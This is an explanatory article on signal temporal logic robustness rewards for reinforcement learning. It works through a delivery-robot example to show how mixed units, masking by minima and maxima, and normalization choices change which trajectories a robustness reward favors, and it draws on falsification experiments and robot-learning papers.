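# Units, unbounded margins and saturation in temporal logic robustness rewards

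## What is a robustness reward, and where do its numbers come from?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a *policy*, by trial and error. At each time step the policy chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a larger total reward. The reward is the only description of the task used in training, so an error in it tends to make the policy behave wrongly.

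Engineers mostly write rewards by hand. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) gives a typical example for a simulated arm that must reach a point without touching two obstacles. The reward is one constant times the distances to the obstacles, minus another constant times the distance to the goal. The designer has to choose both constants, and no particular value of the sum marks the task as done. For a robustness reward, the designer instead writes the requirements as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. A fixed procedure then turns the formula and a recorded trajectory into one number, the robustness, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirements and negative if it breaks them. The learner's reward is that number or something computed from it.

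### The language

A signal is any measured quantity that changes over time, such as a speed, a distance or a battery level. The smallest part of an STL formula is a predicate, which is an inequality on the signal, such as "clearance is above 0.5 m". "And", "or" and "not" combine predicates as usual. "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment in a time interval, and "eventually" means that it holds at least once. The designer can set limits on the interval ("eventually, within 30 seconds") or let it cover the whole trajectory. The formal definitions derive "always" and "eventually" from another operator, "until", which the examples here don't need.

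These few pieces can express complex requirements because they nest. Maler and Ničković's monitoring framework checks simulations of mixed analogue and digital circuits. In one of their examples, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Requirements for robots are often simpler. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a tutorial by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), gives the example of a mobile robot that must always stay within range of a wifi router. Expressing that requirement takes one predicate and one "always".

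The running example from here on is a delivery robot with three requirements:

always (clearance > 0.5 m) **and** eventually (distance to goal < 1 m) **and** always (battery > 20 percent)

Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and all three intervals cover the whole delivery. As a logical statement, the formula is either true or false for a given run. A robot that passes an obstacle at 0.51 m satisfies the first requirement just as well as one that never comes within ten metres of an obstacle.

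### From inequalities to one number

To get a number, replace each predicate's yes or no with its margin, the signed amount by which the signal meets or misses the limit. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call it the "vertical margin", and on a plot it is just that: the height of the curve above or below the limit line. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, then build the value of the whole formula from the inside out. With "or", "always" and "eventually" written out, their definition comes to this:

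| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > c | f(x(t)) − c |
| f(x) < c | c − f(x(t)) |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always φ | the smallest robustness of φ at any time in the interval |
| eventually φ | the largest robustness of φ at any time in the interval |

The minimum suits "and" because a conjunction is only as good as its worst part. "Always" also takes the minimum because it is an "and" across all the moments in the interval. The maxima follow from the sign change. "Eventually φ" means "not always not φ", and flipping the signs, taking the minimum and flipping back gives the maximum.

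Li and colleagues work through a two-step case. The requirement is that s eventually fall below 10, and the trajectory is 11, then 5. The margins are 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5, "eventually" takes the larger, and the robustness is 5. (Their logic is a close relative of STL that leaves out compulsory time limits; the arithmetic is the same.)

Now the delivery robot. Call its first trajectory A, a direct route to the goal, and suppose the log holds five readings:

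| Time | Clearance | Margin over 0.5 m | Distance to goal | Margin under 1 m | Battery | Margin over 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 12.0 m | −11.0 m | 68% | 48 points |
| 10 s | 0.9 m | 0.4 m | 8.5 m | −7.5 m | 66% | 46 points |
| 20 s | 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 5.0 m | −4.0 m | 64% | 44 points |
| 30 s | 1.1 m | 0.6 m | 2.1 m | −1.1 m | 62% | 42 points |
| 40 s | 1.6 m | 1.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 60% | 40 points |

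"Always" picks the lowest clearance margin, 0.2 m, from the tight spot at 20 seconds. "Eventually" picks the highest goal margin, 0.8 m, from the arrival. The battery only drains, so its lowest margin is the last one, 40 points. Three numbers now stand for the whole run, and the two "ands" take the smallest of them: the robustness of A is 0.2. (Two of the three were metres and the third was percentage points. The recipe compares the bare numbers.)

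Trajectory B takes a detour around the clutter. Trajectory C stays out in the open, where clearance has no upper limit, and never arrives. Their margins come from the same calculation:

| Trajectory | Lowest clearance | Clearance margin | Closest approach to goal | Goal margin | Lowest battery | Battery margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 60% | 40 points |
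| B (detour) | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 24% | 4 points |
| C (never arrives) | 5.5 m | 5.0 m | 3.0 m | −2.0 m | 70% | 50 points |

A and B satisfy the formula because all their margins are positive. C violates it, with a robustness of −2.0. Robustness is the smallest margin, so more clearance or battery would not raise C's score.

### Soundness

The method's main attraction is that the sign of the result is trustworthy. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) prove that positive robustness implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and negative robustness implies that it does not. Their result is for metric temporal logic, the timed logic that STL extends with numerical predicates, and it holds for both continuous and sampled signals. For a finite log, the reason is simple. A minimum of several numbers is positive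 exactly when all of them are, which matches "and". A maximum is positive when at least one of them is, which matches "or", and a sign change matches "not". So if the predicates have the right signs, each further step also gives the right sign.

A margin of zero does not determine whether a rule is satisfied. A robot at exactly 0.5 m has a clearance margin of zero whether the rule requires "more than 0.5 m" or "at least 0.5 m", but it complies only with the second. Authors handle this case by convention, and some count zero as satisfied.

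Donzé and Maler wanted the size of the number to show how much noise or modelling error a verdict could survive. They show that if the robustness is r, any other trajectory whose predicate functions stay within r of the original ones at every moment gets the same verdict. For A, this means the run would still pass if the clearance and goal distances were each off by anything under 0.2 m and the battery reading by anything under 0.2 points. The battery reading could in fact be off by far more, but the guarantee is a worst-case one and uses a single figure for every predicate.

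Fainekos and Pappas show that the recipe can also understate the tolerance. For example, if a signal sits at 0 and the formula allows values between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1, each range alone gives a margin of 1, so the robustness is 1. But together the ranges cover −2 to 2, so the signal would have to move by 2 before the formula failed.

The two definitions differ in a way that reward designers inherit, usually without comment. Fainekos and Pappas define a predicate's value as the distance from the signal to the edge of the permitted set. Donzé and Maler use whatever the function in the predicate returns, which is more convenient but leaves the size of the margin to the person who wrote the inequality. Soundness then guarantees the sign of the margin but not its scale.

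### Three ways of paying it out

A robustness value describes a whole trajectory, whereas a reinforcement learner collects rewards step by step and maximizes their total. Most algorithms discount later rewards. For example, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) defines the total, called the return, as the sum of the rewards R at steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each multiplied by γ to the power t, with γ below 1. The formula does not specify how to turn a robustness value into rewards for individual steps, so somebody has to decide.

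The designer can reward the learner once per episode, with the robustness of the complete log. Li and colleagues do this, reasoning that their reward depends on the entire trajectory and so can only come at the end. Their first task is the arm described above, with the formula "eventually always stay within 0.2 of the goal, and always stay outside both obstacles". Each episode lasts 200 time steps, so the learner gets one number as feedback on 200 actions. Li and colleagues report faster learning and better policies than with hand-written rewards. But they measured "better" by robustness, which only their own method was maximizing, so the comparison favors it.

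With this reward, the sign for each episode still shows whether that episode satisfied the specification, but the average over episodes, which the learner maximizes, doesn't show how often episodes satisfy it. Suppose one policy scores 0.2 in every episode, and another scores 1.0 in half its episodes and −0.2 in the other half. The second has the higher average, 0.4, but violates the specification half the time. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues maximize the probability of satisfying the specification instead of expected robustness, and use robustness mainly for evaluation.

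Computing a reward **at every step** gives the learner more information, two hundred numbers instead of one, but each must be computed from an incomplete log. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) therefore computes an interval that must contain the final robustness. Twenty seconds into the delivery robot's run A, for example, the "always clear" margin is 0.2 m and can only fall, while the "eventually at the goal" margin is −4.0 m and can only rise. The final robustness therefore cannot exceed 0.2.

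Standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the present state, but robustness can also depend on the past. Two robots in the same place with the same battery level can have different robustness because one of them brushed a shelf a minute ago. Bozkurt and colleagues describe the usual fix, adding past states to what the policy observes, but point out that this becomes unmanageable when the formula covers a long period. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) avoids long histories by deriving short STL formulas from a video of a task, scoring them over a sliding window of recent steps, and giving that score as a reward at every step. It also derives a long formula for the whole task, which gives a one-time bonus each time the robot completes a new stage. Across four manipulation tasks, the robots succeeded at some point in 85.8 percent of episodes, against 81.5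 percent with the step-by-step reward that came with the tasks. The two rewards differ in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the timing caused the gain.

Summing per-step scores also has a drawback, because a run that violates the requirement can still have a positive return. Suppose the only requirement is clearance, and the reward at each of ten steps is the current margin. Nine steps at 0.5 m and one at −0.3 m add up to 4.2, even though the run violated the requirement. Soundness guarantees that a trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the requirement, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a sum of per-step scores.

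The robustness can also be multiplied by a weight and **added to a separate task reward**, such as 10 for a completed delivery minus a small amount for every second. The added term can use either timing. The sign of the total no longer shows whether the formula is satisfied, and the weight is one more number that the specification does not supply. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a robotics paper that does not involve temporal logic, notes that designers must decide which auxiliary terms to include and how heavily to weigh them, often by trial and error. It uses a second learning system to adjust the weights during training. Atasever and colleagues also need two weights, one for the sliding-window score and one for the stage bonuses, although both of their terms come from STL. There seems to be no published controlled comparison of the three ways of using robustness as a reward with the same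 robot and formula.

Some of the evidence about robustness comes from systems that don't use it as a reward. Zhang and colleagues search for inputs that make a control system fail, by lowering robustness until it turns negative. If the rule is that a car must stay below 120 for 30 seconds, a true-or-false test can't distinguish two drives that comply, but their robustness shows which came closer to breaking the rule and so where to search next. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, learn a model of how the system moves, search for the sequence of actions whose predicted trajectory has the highest robustness, carry out the first action and plan again. One of their test formulas requires a cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track while its pole stays within 12 degrees of upright, so the robustness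 is a minimum over a displacement and an angle.

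## Why do units decide what a minimum rewards?

The delivery robot's battery requirement reads "always above 20 percent". Suppose its software stores the battery level as a fraction between 0 and 1, so the programmer writes "always above 0.2" instead. The same runs satisfy both versions. But every battery margin is now a hundred times smaller, while the margins in metres that it is compared with in the minimum stay the same.

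| Trajectory | Clearance margin | Goal margin | Battery margin in percent | Robustness | Battery margin as a fraction | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | **0.2** | 0.40 | **0.2** |
| B (detour) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4 | **0.6** | 0.04 | **0.04** |
| C (never arrives) | 5.0 | −2.0 | 50 | **−2.0** | 0.50 | **−2.0** |

With the battery in percent, B scores 0.6 and A scores 0.2, so training favors B's wide detour, which ends with 24 percent charge. With the battery as a fraction, B's score drops to 0.04 while A's stays at 0.2, so training favors A's direct route, which passes an obstacle at 0.7 m. In both cases A and B satisfy the formula and C violates it, because multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign.

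If the software counts each percentage point of battery as k, A's robustness is the smaller of 0.2 and 40k, and B's is the smaller of 0.6 and 4k. B scores higher when 4k is more than 0.2, so the order flips at k = 0.05, where the reward treats one point of battery as equal to 5 cm of distance. Recording battery as a percentage sets this exchange rate at 1 m per point, and recording it as a fraction sets it at 1 cm per point. A programmer choosing a data format probably did not intend either rate.

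Only the relative size of the units matters. Multiplying all three margins by 100 multiplies every robustness value by 100 and doesn't change the ranking. But switching the distances from metres to centimetres while leaving the battery in percent flips the ranking, as before. A's margins become 20, 80 and 40, B's become 100, 60 and 4, and A ranks higher because its minimum is 20 and B's is 4.

Units also affect the rewards of failed runs, and most runs may fail early in training. For example, a robot might drive in circles, avoid obstacles, get within 3 m of the goal and finish with 5 percent battery, which gives it a goal margin of −2 m and a battery margin of −15 points. A second robot that never leaves its starting point, 12 m from the goal, has a goal margin of −11 m and plenty of battery. With the battery in percent, the circling robot scores −15 and the stationary one −11, so the reward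 favors staying put. Expressing the battery as a fraction raises the circling robot's score to −2 and leaves the other at −11, so the reward favors getting closer to the goal.

### Masking

The binding predicate is the one whose margin sets the value of the minimum or maximum. In trajectory B, with the battery level expressed as a fraction, the battery predicate binds at 0.04, so the robot could cut its clearance margin from 1.0 m to 0.05 m and receive the same reward. Masking occurs when a change in one predicate's margin doesn't affect the reward because another predicate is binding.

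The learner gets no information about a masked requirement until its margin becomes the smallest. Some algorithms follow the slope of the reward, which is zero with respect to a masked margin. Others compare the scores of whole episodes, and two episodes that differ only in a masked margin get the same score. In the example, clearance affects the reward again once its margin falls below 0.04 m, when the robot is less than 54 cm from an obstacle.

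Masking happens with a single unit too. "Always" takes the lowest clearance margin of the run, so in trajectory A the tight spot at 20 seconds masks the clearance at every other moment. Li and colleagues argue that masking can be useful because it concentrates learning on whatever currently holds the robot back. If the robot is nowhere near the toaster, for example, there is no reason to penalize it for a possible collision with it. They call the terms that set the minimum at a given moment the "active functions" and describe them as bottlenecks.

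That argument holds only if the smallest margin belongs to the requirement that most needs work. This is plausible when the margins share a unit. A robot with 0.2 m to spare at an obstacle and 0.8 m to spare at the goal should probably prioritize the obstacle. When the margins are 0.2 m and 0.04 of a battery, which number is smaller depends on the data format, such as whether charge is recorded as a fraction or a percentage. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of masking the scale problem, in which a difference in unit or numerical size determines which predicate sets the minimum.

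A maximum masks in the other direction, because the largest margin hides the rest. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for a car: whenever the engine turns faster than 4000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the speed must be above 20. In logic, "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", so at each moment the robustness is the larger of two margins:

max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

At 3000 rpm and a speed of 30, the engine margin is 1000 and the speed margin is 10, so the robustness is 1000. It would still be 1000 if the speed dropped to 5, well below the limit. At a speed of 30, the speed margin determines the robustness only above 3990 rpm, and the engine margin then has no effect, even past the engine's limit of 4000 rpm. If the designer measures the engine in revolutions per hour, the limit becomes 240,000, and the speed margin has no effect until the engine is within a sixth of one rpm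 of its limit.

According to Zhang and colleagues, most specifications in industry have this shape, "always, if this trigger occurs, then this countermeasure follows". They also point out that replacing the minimum and maximum with other fixed operations, such as addition and multiplication, doesn't remove the scale problem. If the engine margin is 1000 and the speed margin is 10, the engine margin still dominates their sum.

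### What a mixed minimum measures

When all the margins in a formula share one unit, its robustness has a simple physical meaning. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a logic that is related to STL but more expressive. Signal first-order logic can require, for instance, that a signal return to its value before a disturbance. In the paper's example, a signal must settle within 10 time units of a switch and then stay within 0.5 of some constant level for 8 time units. The designer doesn't fix the level. After one switch, the signal's steadiest stretch of 8 time units ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375. The signal strays up to 0.625 from it, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. The signal would meet the requirement if its peak were 0.125 lower and its lowest points 0.125 higher.

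Chalupa and colleagues note that each predicate's margin carries the unit of the quantity it compares. When a formula combines predicates with different physical units, the maximum in a disjunction compares incompatible quantities, and the result lacks a direct physical interpretation. They add that their logic inherits this limitation from standard STL robustness, and they suggest dividing signals and limits by known operating bounds to make all the numbers dimensionless.

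A robustness value that mixes units is still correct. Donzé and Maler's guarantee, that a verdict holds under any error smaller than the robustness, applies to trajectory B in both versions. With the battery in percent, B's robustness is 0.6, so the run would still pass if the distances were off by less than 0.6 m and the battery reading by less than 0.6 percentage points. With the battery as a fraction, the robustness is 0.04, so the run would still pass with errors of less than 4 cm in the distances and less than 4 percentage points in the battery. Someone who sees only "0.6" or "0.04", though, can tell that B satisfies the formula but not how comfortably.

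### Measuring the effect

The clearest measurements of the scale problem come from falsification, the search for a counterexample, meaning an input that makes a control system's robustness negative.

Zhang and colleagues changed only the units in three rules, two for a simulated car with an automatic transmission and one for a simulated fuel controller. For each rule, they multiplied one output of the simulation and the corresponding limit in the rule by the same power of ten, so the same inputs break the rule in every version. They compared Breach, an established falsifier that lowers the ordinary robustness of the whole formula, with their own bandit method, which they built on top of Breach. Both used the same search algorithm, CMA-ES, which improves a population of candidate inputs over many rounds.

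Each rule came in five variants with limits of increasing difficulty, and each tool got 30 attempts per variant. Adding up the variants gives the number of successful searches out of 150:

| Rule | Output rescaled | Tool | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and rpm both below their limits | Speed | Breach | 148 | 56 | 2 | – | 1 |
| | | Bandit | 147 | 140 | 138 | – | 140 |
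| In a certain gear, speed above its limit | Speed | Breach | 150 | 101 | 77 | – | 99 |
| | | Bandit | 147 | 146 | 141 | – | 147 |
| In a certain mode, fuel mixture close to its target | Deviation from target | Breach | – | 72 | 83 | 26 | 24 |
| | | Bandit | – | 82 | 89 | 85 | 75 |

(A dash marks a factor that the experiment did not include for that rule.)

For the speed-and-rpm rule, changing the unit of speed takes Breach from almost certain success to almost certain failure. The effects on the other two rules are smaller and don't always grow with the factor. On the gear rule, Breach does worse at 10 than at 1000. The bandit method's results barely change with the unit, but removing the scale problem doesn't make a difficult specification easy. On the hardest fuel variant, the bandit method fails in at least 23 of 30 attempts at every factor.

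Scaling signals to a similar size by eye can make the search worse. In one variant of the first rule, speed must stay below 135 and rpm below 4780. Multiplying speed by 10 raises its limit to 1350, which puts both limits in the thousands, but Breach's successes fall from 10 out of 30 to none. Zhang and colleagues monitored the search and found that Breach was trying to break the rpm limit, which no input to this car can do.

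Suppose a test drive reaches a speed of 120 and 4700 rpm. The raw margins are 15 for speed and 80 for rpm, so the speed margin is the minimum, and the search tries to make the car go faster. After the rescaling, the margins are 150 and 80. The rpm margin is now the minimum, so the search tries to raise the rpm instead, but the car can't break that limit. Dividing speed by 100 makes the two signals even more unequal, but it also makes the speed margin almost always the smaller one. The search then mostly targets the speed limit, which the car can break, and this explains the 148 successes.

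So a scale can bias the search even if it makes the numbers look alike. The best scale for this search depended on which of the two limits the car could exceed, and nobody running a falsifier knows that beforehand.

A policy in training can get stuck in a similar way, because it tries to raise the minimum and stalls when no action can improve the smallest margin. If the delivery robot's battery is measured as a fraction, even a full charge gives a margin of only 0.8, so no run can score higher, whatever its clearance. The success counts don't carry over to training, because a falsifier stops once it has broken one part of a conjunction, whereas a policy has to satisfy every part.

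### Searching one requirement at a time

The bandit method avoids the scale problem by never putting the two margins into the same minimum. It is named after a standard problem in learning theory, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next without knowing their average payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but trying them all equally wastes money on bad ones.

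Zhang and colleagues treat the two halves of an "and" formula as two slot machines. In each round, the method picks one half, such as "speed below 135", and searches for an input that lowers the robustness of that half alone, using only what earlier rounds found out about it. If the robustness turns negative, the search ends, because violating either half violates the whole formula. Otherwise, the method computes a reward for that half and picks again.

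If the payout were the drop in robustness, measured in rpm or km/h, the scale problem would come straight back. The method therefore uses a ratio, the hill-climbing gain:

gain = (highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far

Both values belong to the same half of the formula. A half that the method hasn't tried yet has a gain of zero. If the search has lowered the speed margin from 50 to 20 and the rpm margin from 1000 to 900, the gains are 30/50 = 0.6 and 100/1000 = 0.1. In revolutions per hour, the second margin would fall from 60,000 to 54,000, and the gain would still be 0.1 because the unit appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

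In the version that performed best, the method picks the half with the highest value of

average gain + c × √(2 ln(k − 1) / N)

where k is the number of the current round, N is the number of times the method has picked that half, and c is a constant. The first term favors the half on which the search has made progress. The second is larger for a half that the method has neglected, so it eventually gets another try. With the speed-and-rpm rule, the rpm search soon stops making progress, and most of the later rounds go to speed.

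"Or" takes more care, because both halves have to fail at the same moment, not one at 5 seconds and the other at 20 seconds. The method measures the margin of the chosen half only at moments when the other half is false, so a negative value at any of those moments means that both halves fail together. This works if each half is fairly easy to break separately, since otherwise there would rarely be any moments to measure.

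Part of the bandit method's advantage is unrelated to units. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on 60 specifications built from 11 rules and left in their original scales, and its average success rate was higher than Breach's for all 11 rules. On the speed-and-rpm rule, with three easier variants included, the average rose from 14.1 successes out of 30 with Breach to 28.2 with the bandit method. Trying both halves of a rule, instead of following whichever one binds as Breach does, helps in general. The better evidence about units is that the bandit rows in the table vary little from left to right.

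The bandit method handles formulas with only two parts. A 2021 successor, *QB-robustness* (for "quantitative" and "Boolean"), extends it to formulas with more parts and deeper nesting. At each "and" or "or", QB-robustness computes a number for one chosen part and only checks whether the others are true or false. If one of the others makes an "and" false or an "or" true, that determines the sign. Otherwise the value is the margin of the chosen part. The sign always agrees with the truth of the formula, and the calculation never compares two unlike margins.

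A car with five gears might have to satisfy the rule "gear below 6 and speed below 130". It can't break the gear condition, whose margin is always between 1 and 5. Ordinary robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it equals the gear margin until the car is within a few km/h of its speed limit. Until then, a search that lowers robustness gets almost no information about speed. When speed is the chosen part, QB-robustness checks that the gear is below 6 and returns the speed margin. Choosing the gear would give the search no guidance, so a falsifier that uses QB-robustness has to find out which part to choose. ForeSee, the tool that implements it, does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a trial-and-error method best known from computer Go. It explores the branches of the formula and returns more often to those where the search has made progress, measured by a ratio much like the hill-climbing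 gain.

In tests on 30 specifications, with 30 runs each and a limit of 900 seconds per run, ForeSee had a higher success rate than Breach on 25. On four of these, including one adapted from the gear example, Breach found a counterexample in at most 2 runs and ForeSee in at least 29. Breach did better on four others, one of them by a wide margin. An input had to break every part of that specification at once to violate it, and each part was hard to break. No part was best to concentrate on, so ForeSee gained nothing from the time it spent looking for one. A rescaling test on the speed-and-rpm rule agreed with the earlier result. Breach did worst when rescaling brought both signals into the thousands, and best when it made speed even smaller.

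A reward designer can't use either method as it stands. A falsifier can work on speed for a while and then on rpm because it keeps only the run that succeeds. A policy needs to manage both battery and clearance in the same run, and if it trains on battery alone and then on clearance alone, it could lose the first skill while learning the second.

### The toast-placing robot

Li, Vasile and Belta's 2016 paper also contains an early case of mixed units in a reinforcement learning reward. Every predicate in the paper's simulated tasks was a distance, so those tasks didn't mix units. In its third task, a real two-armed Baxter robot learned to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula requires that the hand never hit the table or the toaster, that it eventually reach the slot, that the gripper stay closed until then, and that the gripper stay open afterward. The first two requirements involve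 the position and orientation of the hand. The other two also involve the gripper, whose position ranges from 0 (fully closed) to 100.

Li and colleagues normalized the gripper margins by hand to match the scale of the other predicates, so that learning would treat all parts of the formula equally. The formula also includes orientation, but they mention normalizing only the gripper.

With raw units, the last part of the formula could have failed to reward progress in opening the gripper. "If the hand is in the slot, the gripper stays open afterwards" is another disjunction, so its robustness at each moment is the larger of two margins: the hand's margin for being outside the slot, and the lowest gripper margin from then on. Suppose the hand is 1 cm inside the slot region and the gripper counts as open above 90 (the paper doesn't give the actual limit). The first margin is −0.01 m. With the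 gripper fully closed, the second is −90. The maximum is therefore −0.01, and it stays there even as the gripper opens to 89. It begins to rise only at 89.99, so before then this part of the reward gives no signal that opening the gripper helps. If the designer divides the gripper margins by 1000, the value begins to rise at 80.

Training ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes, each about six seconds long. The learning algorithm gives each episode in a round a weight proportional to exp(R/η), where R is its robustness and η controls how much more weight the best episodes get. It then moves the policy towards the episodes with the largest weights. Suppose a round contains the delivery robot's trajectories A and B, and η is 0.2. B's weight is about 7.4 times A's if the battery is in percent, but A's is about 2.2 times B's if the battery is a fraction, so the choice of units would change the direction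 in which the policy moves.

The algorithm recalculates η from the rewards in each round, so multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies η by 100 and leaves the weights unchanged. But this correction applies to the finished robustness values, after the minima and maxima have selected the binding margins, so it can't undo a poor choice of relative units.

After training, the robot placed the toast successfully in all 10 trials. A policy trained with a hand-written reward for the same task failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. That reward was a weighted sum of the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the error in the gripper position. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand. They attribute the failure partly to the reward's dependence on the relative size of the weights, and say that an exhaustive search for better ones on a physical robot is infeasible.

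They also say that their own reward may have a similar weakness. If one part of the formula changes on a different scale from the rest, the learner may focus entirely on that part and fail to improve on the others. They conclude that proper normalization is required and leave automatic normalization to future work.

The experiment can't show how much the normalization contributed, because the paper reports no run with the raw 0 to 100 scale. Comparing against the hand-written reward can't show this either, because that reward has an entirely different structure and also depended on a person choosing how to weigh gripper units against metres. The 10 successes show that a hand-scaled robustness reward can teach this task, but the warning about scaling rests on reasoning about minima and maxima.

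A controlled test could borrow the design of the falsification experiments. The experimenter would multiply one signal and its limit by powers of ten, then retrain with the same algorithm and random seeds. They would have to compare the resulting policies by the share of runs that satisfy the formula, because robustness itself changes with the unit.

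## How can predicates be put on a common scale?

A designer can divide each predicate's margin by its own positive constant before taking any minimum or maximum, since this doesn't change the margin's sign, but choosing the constants is the hard part.

For the delivery robot, the ranking of A's direct route and B's detour flipped at an exchange rate of 5 cm per battery point. If the designer divides clearance margins by c and battery margins by b, the exchange rate is c/b. B then ranks higher when c/b is above 5 cm per point, as long as clearance binds in A and the battery binds in B.

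### Dividing by the largest possible margin

Range normalization divides a margin by the largest value it can take:

normalized margin = margin / largest possible margin

The largest battery margin is 80 points, when the battery is full, and the largest goal margin is 1 m, when the robot is exactly at its goal. Clearance has no natural maximum, so the designer has to choose one. If the robot's distance sensor reads no further than 5.5 m, the largest clearance margin it can record is 5 m.

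| Trajectory | Clearance ÷ 5 m | Goal ÷ 1 m | Battery ÷ 80 points | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.04** |
| B (detour) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | **0.05** |
| C (never arrives) | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0.625 | **−2.0** |

B wins narrowly. Recording the battery as a fraction no longer affects the result, because it shrinks the margin and its maximum by the same factor.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, argue for normalization using the example of a similar robot. Its position ranges from 0 to 10 and must be above 5, and its battery level ranges from 0 to 100 and must be above 30. At position 6 with a battery level of 80, the margins are 1 and 50, so the robustness is 1. It is still 1 if the battery level drops to 31. They conclude that normalization is essential in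 practice.

Their version divides by the full width of the signal's range instead of the largest margin. The two margins become 1/10 = 0.1 and 50/100 = 0.5, and the battery level affects the minimum once it falls below 40 instead of 31. Normalization reduces the masking in this example but doesn't remove it, since a battery level of 45 still gets the same score as 80.

Mehdipour and colleagues need a common scale for another reason too. They replace the minimum with a score that depends on every margin, which they call arithmetic-geometric mean robustness. When all m parts of an "and" have positive normalized margins η₁ to ηₘ, the score is

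((1 + η₁) × (1 + η₂) × … × (1 + ηₘ))^(1/m) − 1

If any part fails, the score is instead the plain average of the margins, with positive ones counted as zero. "Always" applies the same rule to the moments in its interval, and "or" and "eventually" use it with the signs reversed. The score's sign still shows whether the formula is true. If two parts joined by "and" hold with margins of 0.2 and 1, the score is √(1.2 × 2) − 1 = 0.55, while margins of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.2, although the minimum is 0.2 in both cases.

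Adding 1 to every margin makes sense only if 1 means something similar for each. In the paper, 1 is the highest possible satisfaction. With raw units, it would be 1 m of clearance or 1 percentage point of battery. When the "and" rule is applied to the delivery robot's raw margins, A scores 3.46 and B scores 1.52 with the battery in percent, but A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.49 with the battery as a fraction. The ranking still depends on how the battery level is expressed, so averaging doesn't replace normalization.

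Mehdipour and colleagues also tested their score on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions in turn. They planned the robot's movements in advance, added random noise to the controls and ran 100 simulations. Plans that maximized a smoothed version of ordinary robustness failed 58 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for plans that maximized the new score. Every predicate in the task was about position, so the result is evidence for averaging but not for normalization.

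Range normalization has a weakness, because the range may have little to do with the task. If the delivery robot's sensor reads only to 3.5 m, the largest clearance margin is 3 m. A's score rises to 0.067, B's stays at 0.05, and A wins. Dividing by the width of the signal has a similar problem, since the winner can change with the building even when the two routes and the three requirements stay the same. In a building where the robot can be at most 12 m from its goal, B scores 0.04 and A 0.036. In a building where it can be 20 m away, B's normalized goal margin falls to 0.03 and A wins.

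Negative margins need separate treatment, because the largest possible shortfall can be very different from the largest surplus. A flat battery has a margin of −20 points, or −0.25 after division by 80. If the robot also stops 26 cm outside the goal region, its normalized goal margin is −0.26, so the minimum of the two doesn't reflect the flat battery. One remedy is to divide negative margins by the largest possible shortfall, such as 20 points for the battery and 11 m for the goal, which preserves the sign of every margin.

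The usual rescaling in machine learning maps the range from lowest to highest onto −1 to 1, which can change a margin's sign. Battery margins run from −20 to 80, so a margin of 30 would become 0, and trajectory B, with a margin of 4 points, would appear to violate the battery rule. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the signal and its threshold together before subtracting.

### Dividing by the threshold

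Threshold normalization uses the limit that is already in the predicate:

normalized margin = margin / |threshold|

The result is the fraction by which the run beats or misses the limit. A clearance of 0.7 m against a limit of 0.5 m is 40 percent more than required, so it scores 0.4.

| Trajectory | Clearance ÷ 0.5 m | Goal ÷ 1 m | Battery ÷ 20 points | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | **0.4** |
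| B (detour) | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| C (never arrives) | 10.0 | −2.0 | 2.5 | **−2.0** |

Now A wins, with twice B's score. Range normalization equates one battery point with 5/80 m, or 6.25 cm, of clearance, while threshold normalization equates it with 0.5/20 m, or 2.5 cm. The ranking flips between these values, at 5 cm per battery point. Both schemes are reasonable and remove the effect of the original units, but they would train the robot to take different routes.

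The two schemes agree on any predicate that puts an upper limit on a quantity that can't be negative. For example, the largest possible margin for "distance to goal < 1 m" is 1 m, the same as its threshold. The schemes differ on predicates that set a lower limit, such as those for clearance and battery.

Threshold normalization needs only the formula, and it works for unbounded margins. No standard paper seems to present it as a method or test it as a reward.

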